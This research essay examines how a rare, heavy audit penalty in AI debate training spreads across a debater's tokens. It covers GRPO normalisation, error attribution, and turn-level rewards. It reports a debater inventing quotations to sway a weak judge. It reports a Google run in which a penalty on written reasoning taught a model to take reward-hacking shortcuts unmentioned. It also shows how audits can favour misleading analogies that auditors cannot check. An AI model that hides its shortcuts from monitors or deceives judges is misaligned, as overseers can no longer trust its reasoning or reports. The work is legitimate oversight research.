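# Assigning an audit penalty to the flawed step of an AI debate

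## How does an audit penalty reach the words of a debate?

AI debate is a way to train language models in which two models argue about a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. It belongs to scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Judges make mistakes, so a developer might add audits, which are slow, thorough checks of a small sample of debates, and heavily penalise any debater that made a false claim. The penalty is a single number for the whole debate, even though the false claim may be only one sentence long. Working out how much each action contributed to a later reward or penalty is called credit assignment, a long-standing problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding and penalising what it does.

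### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Two agents see a question, each gives an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A judge then reads the exchange and decides who won. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of passports, but can follow the point once someone raises it. Two capable opponents pick out the line of argument that decides the answer, so the judge has to check only that line. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

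The agents learn by self-play, in which a model argues against a copy of itself and training makes the winning side's behaviour more likely. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) applied this to mathematics problems. One model played both Alice, who solves a problem, and Bob, who attacks the solution. A smaller model, which was not updated during training, judged each exchange eight times. Each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. With debate, the verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer than in training with the same judge but no opponent, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

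The transcript is the full record of one debate. A turn is one speech by one debater, and a step is a single claim or inference within a turn, small enough for someone to judge true or false.

### The audit and its price

The judge alone decides a debater's reward in this game, and sometimes rewards false claims. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge further, Bob began inventing quotations and wrongly claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a strong debater with a weaker judge on code and logic puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings, but in the other two the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Human judges also make many mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026),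 in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate on an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

None of these experiments included an audit penalty. Under such a penalty, an auditor draws a fraction *q* of transcripts at random and checks every claim in them, with whatever time and tools that takes. A debater who made a false claim loses *P* points, whatever the judge awarded. If the auditor never misses a false claim, a flawed transcript has an expected penalty of *qP*.

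If *q* = 1% and *P* = 100, the expected penalty is one point. When a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, this equals the difference between winning and losing. A lie that turned certain defeat into certain victory would therefore break even on average, and a less useful lie would lose points.

This is the reasoning of the economist Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to language models in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. In their model, a system that answers questions does better to answer honestly when the probability of an audit, multiplied by the gap between the reward for passing and the reward for failing, exceeds the extra gain from a persuasive wrong answer. They also train the auditor, and a heavy penalty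 leaves it little to catch and therefore less incentive to check. A developer who sets a fixed *q* avoids this problem.

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more probable. No model has to think about fines. A driver who gets a speeding ticket knows what it was for, but a debater in training receives a number, which an update rule turns into changes in the probabilities of words.

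### A debate about a drug

Suppose that debater A argues that a drug does more good than harm, and debater B argues the opposite. A speaks in turns 1, 3 and 5, and B replies in turns 2 and 4. Each of A's turns is 300 tokens long, tokens being the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. Turn 1 describes the evidence from trials. Turn 3 is a calculation in four steps, with figures invented for the example:

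1. The drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a quarter.
2. Over five years it causes serious bleeding in 8 of every 1,000 patients.
3. Without the drug, 80 of every 1,000 such patients would have a heart attack in those five years.
4. The drug therefore prevents 20 heart attacks for every 8 bleeds it causes.

The third step is false. The true base rate (the frequency of heart attacks among untreated patients) is 20 in 1,000. A quarter of that is 5, so the drug prevents 5 heart attacks while causing 8 bleeds. If the two are equally bad, it does more harm than good. The false step takes up 40 tokens, and turn 5 relies on its result to sum up A's case.

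The judge has no reason to doubt the figure of 80 and gives A the win. Then the transcript turns up in the audit sample, the auditor looks up the base rate, and A's reward drops from 1 to −99.

### From one number to 900 tokens

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and draws one. Policy-gradient training, named after the "policy" by which a system chooses its actions, adjusts those probabilities once the outcome is known. In its simplest form the change to the model's parameters θ is

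Δθ ∝ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token that the model chose at position t, x is the text it was responding to, and π is the probability it gave to that token. The term ∇ log π is the direction to move the parameters to make the token more likely. Aₜ is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse the outcome was than a baseline. The update makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and it scales with the size of the advantage. The same advantage changes some tokens' probabilities more than others, because the gradient is close to zero for a token that the model was almost certain to write.

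The baseline matters because winning a debate that A wins nine times out of ten should change the model less than winning one that A usually loses. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to predict the reward to expect at each token. That model takes up memory and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when a score usually arrives only at the last one. For these reasons, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), now common, which does without the second model. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The resulting advantage is "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers", in the words of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

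In its ordinary form, with one reward per output, GRPO gives every token of an output the same advantage, regardless of what that token contributed. *DeepSeekMath* states this when it defines the method, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) repeats it when working out the formula for rewards of 0 and 1.

Dividing by the standard deviation has an awkward consequence for audits. Without an audit, in a group of eight debates about the drug of which A wins four, each win has an advantage of +1 and each loss −1. If the auditor penalises one of the wins, the group's average reward falls to −12 and the penalised debate gets an advantage of about −2.65. The other seven all get positive advantages, roughly +0.40 for a win and +0.36 for a loss, including any that used the same false base rate but that the audit missed.

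Raising *P* would hardly change this. No matter how large the penalty is, a single outlier in a group of eight cannot fall below −√7, which is also about −2.65. With the 64 outputs per question that *DeepSeekMath* sampled, the limit is about −7.9. The calculation behind *qP* = 1 therefore no longer holds. Of every hundred debates that A wins with the false figure, about 99 get an advantage near +1 and one gets about −2.65, so on balance training still makes the false figure more likely. A developer who wants the full 100 points to count has to leave out the division or apply the penalty after it.

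Without that division, a few heavily penalised replies can dominate each training update. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) omitted it when they audited small language models during training in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They held the product of audit probability and fine at 1, the same expected penalty as in the drug debate, and varied the mix. Auditing 20% of replies with a fine of 5 produced advantages as low as −7.5, while auditing 2% with a fine of 50 produced advantages as low as −28.7, so that a few penalised replies dominated each update. On Becker's account, the two schemes should deter equally. But the models trained with frequent mild audits beat the starting model in 71.4% of comparisons, against 67.2% with rare severe audits and 66.6% with no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the noisier training signal under rare severe audits.

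Their models wrote single replies to ordinary prompts, and the penalty grew with how much the usual scorer had overrated a reply, so the figures do not transfer directly to debate. Still, a 1% audit with a 100-point penalty is rarer and harsher than anything they tried.

A's update excludes B's words. In the formula they are part of x, the text that A had to respond to, and the sum runs only over tokens that A chose. If the sum included B's turns, the penalty would lower A's probability of writing sentences that A never wrote, perhaps including B's correct objection to the base rate. When one model plays both sides, B's turns do train it, but with B's reward.

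Kenton and colleagues go further and train on only one turn per debate. They pick a turn at random, sample several versions of it, play each version out to the verdict, and treat all earlier turns as fixed context. This doesn't cure the problem. If turn 1 happens to be the one they pick, its tokens take the penalty for whatever A goes on to say in turn 3. In their three-turn debates, moreover, Alice's rebuttal earns the same reward as Alice's opening solution. The drug example uses the plainer arrangement, in which A's three turns count as one output with one advantage:

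| Part of A's text | Tokens | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 300 | Sound |
| Turn 3, outside the third step | 260 | Sound, except that the fourth step works from the false rate |
| Turn 3, third step | 40 | False base rate |
| Turn 5 | 300 | Relies on the result of turn 3 |

Of the 900 tokens that the penalty pushes down, 860 lie outside the false step. That is almost 96%.

Training for software agents has the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes how one wrong tool call at turn 3 draws the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that works for shorter outputs. A debater's 900 tokens are short by that standard, since solutions to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 and agents often produce more than 100,000. A bigger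 worry than length in debate may be that false steps tend to come in particular kinds of argument, such as calculation, so a debater might learn to stop calculating altogether.

### First errors and decisive errors

Aiming the penalty better requires deciding what counts as the mistake, and more than one step can count. The first error is the earliest false or invalid step, which in the drug debate is the base rate in the third step of turn 3. The fourth step inherits the error, so its conclusion is false even though its arithmetic is correct, and turn 5 repeats that conclusion. An auditor who marks each claim true or false will mark all three as false, while an auditor who looks for where the reasoning went wrong will mark only the base rate.

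In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), a study of why software agents fail, an error is decisive if replacing the action at that step with a correct one would turn the failure into a success. More than one step can meet this test. If the failure in the drug debate is the judge's wrong verdict, a correct base rate in turn 3 would have prevented it, and a frank retraction in turn 5 probably would have too. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) acknowledges such cases and, like the earlier paper, chooses the earliest step that qualifies. By that convention, the false base rate is both the first error and the decisive one.

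When a debater repairs a mistake, the first error may not be the one that led to the verdict. Suppose A had also overstated the size of a trial in turn 1, then withdrawn the figure after B objected. That would be the first error, but it would have played no part in the verdict. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), a test set of long agent runs, excludes repaired errors for this reason. It also excludes later steps that merely carry out, pass on or expose an existing error, so under its rules turn 5 would not be penalized.

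In an example from *DeFA* (2026), an agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and a final count is produced at step 19. *DeFA* attributes the failure to the comparison at step 16, although it only became visible at step 19. *SIRCA* (2026) points out that a step's effect on the outcome is often not enough to assign blame in such cases, because it does not distinguish the step where an error began from the steps that passed it on.

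These definitions are based on agents that either complete a task or fail at it. An audited debate can go wrong in two ways: the judge can reach the wrong verdict, or the transcript can contain a false claim. One can happen without the other. A's withdrawn trial size didn't harm the verdict, but a rule that penalises every false claim would still deduct 100 points from A. The developer has to decide what the penalty is for before deciding where to apply it. Some transcripts have no identifiable step to penalise. In what *Debate update* calls an obfuscated argument, the conclusion is false but neither debater can say which step is wrong.

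Even in the drug debate, which is an easier case, it is unsettled which tokens should carry the 100-point penalty. An even spread puts about 4 points on the false step and 96 on everything else. Putting the whole penalty on turn 3 also penalizes two sound steps. Putting it on the 40 false tokens leaves turn 5 unpenalized for repeating a false result. Rewards for single turns, shares inferred from past verdicts, and labels on the false step are all attempts to decide where the penalty should go.

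## What does a debater learn when every turn is punished alike?

One penalised debate makes A's sound sentences less likely along with the false one. But A learns from thousands of debates, and most of the effects on sound sentences cancel out. The remaining effects can still make a debater less likely to use a whole style of argument, such as explicit calculation. The few penalised transcripts may contain a lot of calculation by chance. Calculation may also actually bring more penalties, either because it produces more errors or because it makes them easier to catch. Or the effect may be spillover, because the same parameters produce every sentence and an update that makes one less likely also changes the likelihood of others.

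### The average push on a harmless choice

Suppose A is choosing a token that has no effect on whether the debate will contain a false claim, or on whether an auditor will catch it. Let *c* be the probability that A ends up paying the penalty *P*. Since *c* is the same for every token A could write, the average update from that choice is

−P · c · Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = −P · c · Σ ∇π(y) = 0

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y. Their probabilities add up to one before and after any change to the parameters, so the changes add up to zero. A penalty that falls equally often on every option cannot make all of them less likely.

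Suppose A opens turn 3 with a calculation in 30% of debates and an analogy in 70%, and that the choice has no effect on *c*. The model gives each option a raw score, which it converts into a probability. With *P* = 100, each penalised debate that used a calculation lowers the score for calculating by 100 × 0.7 = 70, and each penalised debate that used an analogy raises that same score by 100 × 0.3 = 30. On average there are three penalised calculations for every seven penalised analogies, so the changes cancel, since 3 × 70 = 7 × 30. A misplaced penalty on text unrelated to the error is therefore noise that averages out over enough debates.

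According to *VeriGate* (2026), training on outcomes alone "cannot separate genuinely useful steps from incidental or spurious ones". This is true of a single transcript, but across many transcripts an incidental step appears in both good and bad ones, so its rewards and penalties offset each other. *STRIDE* (2026) found a similar pattern in mathematical solutions, where some of the words a model was least certain about choosing occurred about as often in correct solutions as in wrong ones.

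### Ten penalised transcripts

The developer needs more debates when the auditor checks less often. Suppose a fraction *f* of debates contains a false claim and the auditor checks a fraction *q* of all debates. A debater then receives a penalty *P* with probability *qf* and no penalty otherwise. The average penalty is *qPf*, and the average squared penalty, called the second moment, is *qP*²*f*. The second moment measures how noisy the penalty is. If the developer keeps *qP* at a fixed value *k*, the second moment is *k*²*f*/*q*, compared with *k*²*f* if every debate were audited with a penalty of *k*. Auditing a fraction *q* therefore multiplies the second moment by 1/*q*. When *q* = 1%, the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many debates for an equally precise update.

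Take 10,000 debates, of which 10% contain a false claim. A 1% audit covers 100 of them and catches about 10. If A calculates in 30% of debates and calculation is harmless, about three of the 10 penalised transcripts should contain a calculation. The actual number varies a good deal:

| Calculations among the 10 penalised transcripts | Probability | Total push on the score for calculating |
|---|---|---|
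| 0 or 1 | 15% | +200 or more |
| 2 to 4 | 70% | between +100 and −100 |
| 5 or more | 15% | −200 or lower |

A push of 200 is large compared with what the judge's verdicts contribute. If a win is worth 1 point, calculation would have to raise A's chance of winning by about 9.5 percentage points for all 10,000 verdicts together to produce a push of +200. Two extra calculations among the penalised transcripts would cancel that. A debater also has many styles. If it uses ten harmless ones, each independently in 30% of debates, there is about an 80% chance that at least one appears in half or more of the penalised transcripts.

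This noise is as likely to reinforce a style as to discourage it, but it can still do lasting damage because a style that has become rare recovers slowly. The push from the judge's verdicts is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of debates in which A uses the style. If a useful style falls from 30% of debates to 3%, that push becomes about seven times weaker.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that GRPO's updates are noisy when successes are rare, because what the model learns from success then depends on a few samples, often only one. Rare penalties make the updates noisy in the same way.

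More audits quickly reduce the chance that a harmless style will be penalized often by coincidence. If the developer audits 10% of the 10,000 debates and cuts the fine to 10 points, it will penalize about 100 transcripts. The chance that a harmless style used in 30% of debates appears in at least half of them is about 1 in 45,000. This requires ten times as many slow, thorough checks.

### When calculating really does cost more

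If a style of arguing brings more penalties on average, more audits won't change that. Suppose that in turn 3, instead of calculating, A compares the drug to a seat belt, which sometimes bruises people but saves far more lives. This comparison is as misleading as the false base rate, since the drug causes more bleeds than it prevents heart attacks. But an auditor can't check it in a reference work, as they could a base rate.

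The earlier calculation of *qP* assumed an auditor who never misses a false claim. A real auditor misses some, so the expected penalty for using a style is *qP* multiplied by how often the style contains a false claim and by how often the auditor catches it. Suppose that *qP* = 1, that A's calculations contain a false claim 10% of the time, and that the auditor catches 95% of those. The expected penalty for calculating is then 0.095 points per debate. If A's analogies mislead 20% of the time but the auditor catches only 30% of those, the expected penalty for using an analogy is 0.06 points. These figures are invented, but they show how training can favour the style that misleads twice as often. The penalty falls most heavily on explicit arguments, with numbers and sources that someone can check. Debate also depends most on these arguments, because an opponent can only refute a claim that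 is definite enough to be wrong.

Better credit assignment will not necessarily remove this bias. Choosing to calculate adds 0.035 points more to the expected penalty than choosing an analogy, so a method that measured each choice's effect exactly would still make the debater less likely to calculate. In that sense the bias comes from the reward itself. Confining the penalty to the tokens of the false claim does break the link between choosing to calculate and being penalized, because the words that open the calculation then receive none of the penalty. But the penalty then no longer reflects how each choice affects the expected reward, so the developer has to justify the rule on other grounds.

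Even with a perfect auditor, A can reduce its penalties either by getting its figures right or by not using figures. Suppose again that A calculates in 30% of debates, that 10% of the calculations contain a false figure, and that A's other arguments contain no errors. With *qP* = 1, the average push against calculating is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021 per debate. The average push against writing the false figure, once A has started a calculation, is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027. So training begins by discouraging both at about the same rate. But a false base rate for one drug matters only in debates about that drug, while the choice to calculate comes up in debates on every subject. The pushes against calculating can therefore add up across subjects, unlike the corrections to individual figures. Pushes toward a general habit of checking figures would add up too, if the model already checks them often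 enough for training to reinforce the habit.

If a model is bad at arithmetic and has no way to improve, a developer may reasonably prefer that it calculate less. But the penalty also discourages calculation when the model calculates well and its errors are merely easy to find.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

An accident at Google gives the closest evidence so far of a model learning to avoid what a penalty can detect. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a shortcut the designers did not intend. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning.

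A passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives results from a small training run that played no part in any production model. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise reflects a real increase in shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

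In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The rise in shortcuts is harder to attribute, since a model can discover more of them as training goes on, even without a penalty on its reasoning.

The penalty reduced the visible sign of the bad behaviour without reducing the behaviour itself. An auditor who mostly catches explicit errors might likewise teach a debater to leave its false premises unstated. But the two settings differ greatly. Google's model had a separate task to do, so it could take a shortcut and not mention it. A debater does nothing but argue, so when it stops asserting a false base rate, that behaviour has actually stopped. The harm comes only if A gives the judge the same false belief in another way, as the seat belt analogy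 does. Google's run did not test for that, and it did not involve rare audits or a 100-point penalty.

### Spillover through shared parameters

The proof that a harmless token gets no push on average looks at one choice at a time, as if training could adjust it without touching any other. In a language model, every choice depends on the same parameters. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, write the connection between two positions n and m in a text as

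K(n, m) = (Jⁿ)ᵀ Jᵐ

Here Jⁿ measures how the model's raw scores at position n change with each parameter. If the scores at n and m depend on the same parameters, K is large, and an update meant for position m also changes what the model writes at n. This holds even when the two positions are in different transcripts.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), Deng, Ren and colleagues measured how penalties on wrong answers affect right ones. They had small models attempt each mathematics problem eight times and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. For each of these problems, they made a single GRPO update on that problem alone, checked how the probability of its right answers had changed, and then reset the model.

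Although the update rewards right answers, their probability often hardly rose, and for a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters it fell on a substantial share of the problems. Deng and colleagues call this lazy likelihood displacement, meaning that after training the log-probability of a correct answer is lower than before, or higher by at most a small margin. When they removed the penalty on wrong answers and kept the reward for right ones, the likelihood of right answers rose far more, on many problems several times as much.

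The affected problems tended to have wrong answers that were nearly right. One problem asks how many primes below 30 are odd. In the wrong answer, the model listed all ten primes correctly, but its list of odd numbers stopped at 27, so it missed 29 and counted eight instead of nine. The penalty fell on the whole answer. The tokens whose penalties most harmed the right answers included "odd", "prime" and "intersection", which belong to any correct solution.

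Deng and colleagues explain this with a formula. Penalising a token harms a right answer more when the model's internal state at that token is closer to its states while writing the right answer, and when its prediction errors in the two places are more similar. They used a score based on the formula to predict which problems would suffer most. For the DeepSeek model, five of the ten problems with the highest scores were among the ten whose right answers gained least. Random guessing would find fewer than two.

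Their remedy, NTHR, removes the penalty from the tokens in wrong answers that have the most harmful influence. To check that the choice of tokens mattered, they also spared an equal number at random. This helped right answers only modestly, while NTHR gave them a consistently larger gain. In full training runs on models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, NTHR raised the average score on five mathematics tests by 0.8 to 2.4 points over ordinary GRPO.

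These gains are less well established than the effect on probabilities. The largest, for the 3-billion-parameter model, comes mostly from a 12.5-point rise on AMC, which is five more correct answers on a 40-question test. The same model did slightly worse on two of the other tests. The ordinary penalty also does little damage overall. It was part of the GRPO training that raised a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model's average from 19.1 to 41.1, and NTHR added only 0.8 to that. Dropping the penalty on wrong answers altogether lowered the average by 1.3 points.

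If the same happens in the drug debate, penalising A's calculation would also make sound calculations less likely in other debates, since they use the same phrases about rates per 1,000 patients. Nobody has measured this in debaters. The single-update test also used only eight answers per problem, so some of the displacement may be noise that would cancel out over a longer run. But if the model's internal states during a false calculation and a sound one are similar enough, penalising the false one will regularly make the sound one less likely too.

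Jiang and colleagues compared the uniform advantage with a more detailed signal. They gave one copy of the model the correct answer and had it act as a teacher, scoring each token of another copy's solution. At about 40% of positions, the teacher's signal and the reward, which is a single number for the whole solution, pushed the parameters in opposing directions. The teacher is unreliable at some positions, so this does not mean that 40% of the reward signal is wrong.

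### Penalising whole wrong answers can still work

How much a uniform penalty hurts may depend on what offsets it. Ordinary GRPO also rewards correct solutions, which offsets some of the penalty that sound steps receive in wrong ones. *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) removes this offset by applying reinforcement learning only to answers that disagree with the majority of a model's attempts, and trains on the agreeing answers in a different way. To protect the sound steps, it exempts half the tokens of each penalised answer, and penalises only tokens to which the model gave a low probability at points where its predictions were otherwise fairly certain.

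In one example from Wang, Lu and colleagues, the model sets up coordinates for a square and then describes a side as vertical when its own coordinates make it horizontal. The penalty applies to that description but not to the routine arithmetic around it. When they removed this exemption and penalised every token, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on three mathematics competitions fell from 46.5% to 45.4%, from 31.6% to 29.5% and from 54.7% to 50.0%. They attribute the drop to damage to correct steps. The comparison did not include a version that exempted a random half of the tokens, so some of the difference may come from the exemption making the total penalty smaller. Even without the exemption, the model scored higher on all three competitions than it had before training.

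A study from 2025 had removed the counterweight completely and found little harm. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model only on its wrong answers, giving every token the same penalty, and another copy only on its right answers. They then measured how often the models solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts:

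| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so neighbouring figures in the last column differ by only two or three problems. The MATH results are more reliable. Training with penalties alone brought the model almost level with GRPO on the first attempt, and the model could still solve as many problems in 256 attempts as before training. Training with rewards alone reduced the number it could solve in 256 attempts. This is evidence against the worry that penalties narrow what a model can do, though it covers only how many problems the model can solve, not how it argues.

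In the idealised update, the two kinds of training are equivalent on average, because giving 1 point for a right answer and giving −1 for a wrong one differ by a constant, which cancels as *c* did above. Their results differed in practice, so the difference must come from finite samples and the details of the update, which also give rise to the chance effects of an audit.

An audit gives a debater far fewer penalties to learn from than the model trained by Zhu and colleagues received. They sampled 8,192 answers per batch. If the model did about as well on the training problems as on the MATH test, its first batch contained some 3,000 wrong answers, each penalised by one point. In the example above, only 10 of 10,000 debates were penalised, by 100 points each. The mathematics checker also compared every final answer with the correct one, so a vague solution with a wrong answer was no safer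 than an explicit one. These results therefore suggest that uniform penalties can work when they are frequent, mild and equally likely to catch every kind of error, though penalties from an audit of debates may have none of these properties.

Zhu and colleagues also explain why the penalty did so little unintended harm. It barely changes the probability of routine words that the model was almost certain to write, because their gradient is close to zero. When a token is penalised, the probability it loses goes to the alternatives, with the likeliest gaining most. In mathematics this often helps, because a capable model already gives the right step a fair probability.

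The penalty affects the choice between calculation and analogy more than it affects near-certain words. If a debater calculates 30% of the time, its score for calculating moves about twenty times as much as its score for a word it was 99% certain to write. If calculating becomes less likely, the lost probability goes mainly to the styles the debater already uses most, whether or not an auditor can check them.

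## Can each turn be given its own reward?

If an auditor can tell that A's false base rate is in turn 3, the developer can attach the penalty to that turn instead of to the whole transcript. With this turn-level reward, the penalty no longer affects turn 5, but under most training methods it still counts against turn 1. Those methods credit a turn with all the rewards that come after it, because an early move can decide a later one.

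### Where a booked penalty lands

This example leaves out the judge's verdict and assumes for now that the auditor checks every debate. Before A speaks, there is a 10% chance that A will make a false claim during the debate, so the expected penalty is 10 points. Turn 1 is sound and leaves that risk unchanged, but turn 3 makes the penalty certain.

| How the penalty reaches A's turns | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
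|---|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole transcript | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Booked at turn 3, summed from each turn onwards | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| The same, minus a baseline for each turn | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| Change in the expected penalty during the turn | 0 | −90 | 0 |

In the third row, the baseline is the penalty that A could still expect when the turn began, which is 10 points at turns 1 and 3 and zero at turn 5. Subtracting it hardly helps turn 1 in this debate. But in nine out of ten debates with the same opening, A makes no false claim and turn 1 gets +10, so the pushes on turn 1 cancel over many debates. The method in the last row gives turn 1 no net push even in a single debate, because it compares the expected penalty after each turn with the expected penalty before it. This requires a good estimate of the risk partway through an argument, which is hard to get.

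The last row can also assign a penalty to a turn in which the auditor found nothing wrong. Suppose A had ended turn 1 by promising to prove with numbers that the drug prevents more heart attacks than it causes bleeds, and this promise had raised the risk of a false claim from 10% to 40%. Turn 1 would then receive −30 and turn 3 −60, even if every word of turn 1 was true. A rule that penalized only turn 3 would give A no reason to stop making such promises.

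Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, made it adjustable how far a reward travels back. Their method, MT-GRPO, is a version of GRPO for agents that work over several turns, and it computes

credit for turn k = Iₖ + α Iₖ₊₁ + α² Iₖ₊₂ + … + αᴷ⁻ᵏ O

Here Iₖ compares the reward given at turn k with the rewards of other versions of that turn, O does the same for the final outcome, K is the number of turns, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, turn 1 of the drug debate receives the full penalty for turn 3, and with α = 0.5 it receives half. With α = 0 it receives none, but then the judge's verdict, which arrives after the last turn, no longer affects A's first two turns either.

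Wei and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that first searched Wikipedia and then answered a question. They gave the search turn one reward if the search worked and another if the results contained the answer. The model gave exactly the right answer 50.1% of the time, against 33.5% when they merged the same rewards into one number per attempt. This comparison is the informative one because both models had the same rewards and differed in how training assigned them. A model rewarded only for its final answer ended up with no successful searches and no right answers. A program can check with almost no computation whether a search result contains a known answer, but the equivalent check for a turn in a debate is an audit.

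### Replaying one turn from a frozen start

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a debate training method that doesn't require anyone to identify which turn went wrong. The method, which they call prefix-then-diverge, trains on one randomly chosen turn per debate. The training program keeps everything said before that turn (the prefix) fixed, samples several versions of the turn, and continues the debate from each one to the verdict, sampling every later turn once.

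Suppose the program picks turn 3 of the drug debate and samples eight versions. Some use the false base rate of 80, some the true rate of 20, and some the seat belt analogy. All eight follow the same turn 1 and the same reply from B, so those turns can't explain why one version earns more than another. If the program picks turn 5 after a turn 3 with the false rate, all eight versions inherit the error. If all eight were audited, each would lose 100 points, and the penalty would vanish once training subtracted the group's average. Training would therefore not penalize turn 5 for the earlier mistake, even though no auditor had located it.

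Turn 1 is less well protected, because it still receives any penalty for what A says in turn 3. As in the table's third row, this error averages out over many debates but adds noise to each one.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. They kept the true answers out of debate training and used them to measure accuracy. The model trained by debate solved 74.7% of the validation problems at its peak, compared with 72.6% for a model trained with the same judge but no opponent and 77.3% for one trained on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. They ran debate training four times, training without an opponent three times and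 training on the true answers once. They estimate a 99.87% probability that debate was really better than training without an opponent, but warn that this is too confident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

These figures do not show that prefix-then-diverge works better than a single reward for the whole transcript, because all the debate runs used prefix-then-diverge and Kenton and colleagues report no comparison run without it. The main experiment also could not have tested how to divide credit among one debater's turns, because Alice and Bob each spoke only once. Alice spoke a second time in another experiment, where the judge had to answer briefly and without reasoning first. Adding this rebuttal as a third turn improved accuracy, but that result does not show how to reward the turn.

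One way to avoid the problem is to let each debater speak only once. Kenton and colleagues saw no advantage from Alice's rebuttal in preliminary runs with the ordinary judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which tested debate without training and let the critic agree with the solution, also found no benefit from rebuttals. But in the drug debate, A makes the false claim in the second of three speeches, and a developer with a very weak judge may need the extra rounds.

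The method also slows training. Each debate trains only one turn, so in two-turn debates about half of every batch trained Bob. Kenton and colleagues also cut the learning rate by a factor of four to keep the two roles stable, and debate took longer to reach its peak.

### What a replay measures

Suppose that A's actual turn *a* leads to reward R(a), and that another turn *a′* from the same point leads to R(a′). The effect of saying *a* instead of *a′* is

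Δ = E[R(a) − R(a′)]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen next. In a result on what the survey calls restored-state identification, Zhang shows that the average difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of Δ, meaning that it has no tendency to be too high or too low, however noisy it is. Both turns have to start from the same restored state, and the same kind of continuation, the same scoring and the same sources of chance have to follow them.

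A debater's state is easier to restore than a software agent's because it is nearly all text, while an agent may have changed files or web pages. But Zhang points out that feeding the earlier text back into a model isn't quite the same as resuming the interrupted computation, and recommends repeating identical branches to see how much they differ by chance. Debaters may also reason in private before they speak, and if a later turn depends on that reasoning, the program has to restore it too.

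The measured effect of a turn depends on the opponent. A false base rate may win the debate against an opponent who never checks figures and lose it against one who does. In self-play, the opponent changes during training, so the effect of the same sentence changes too.

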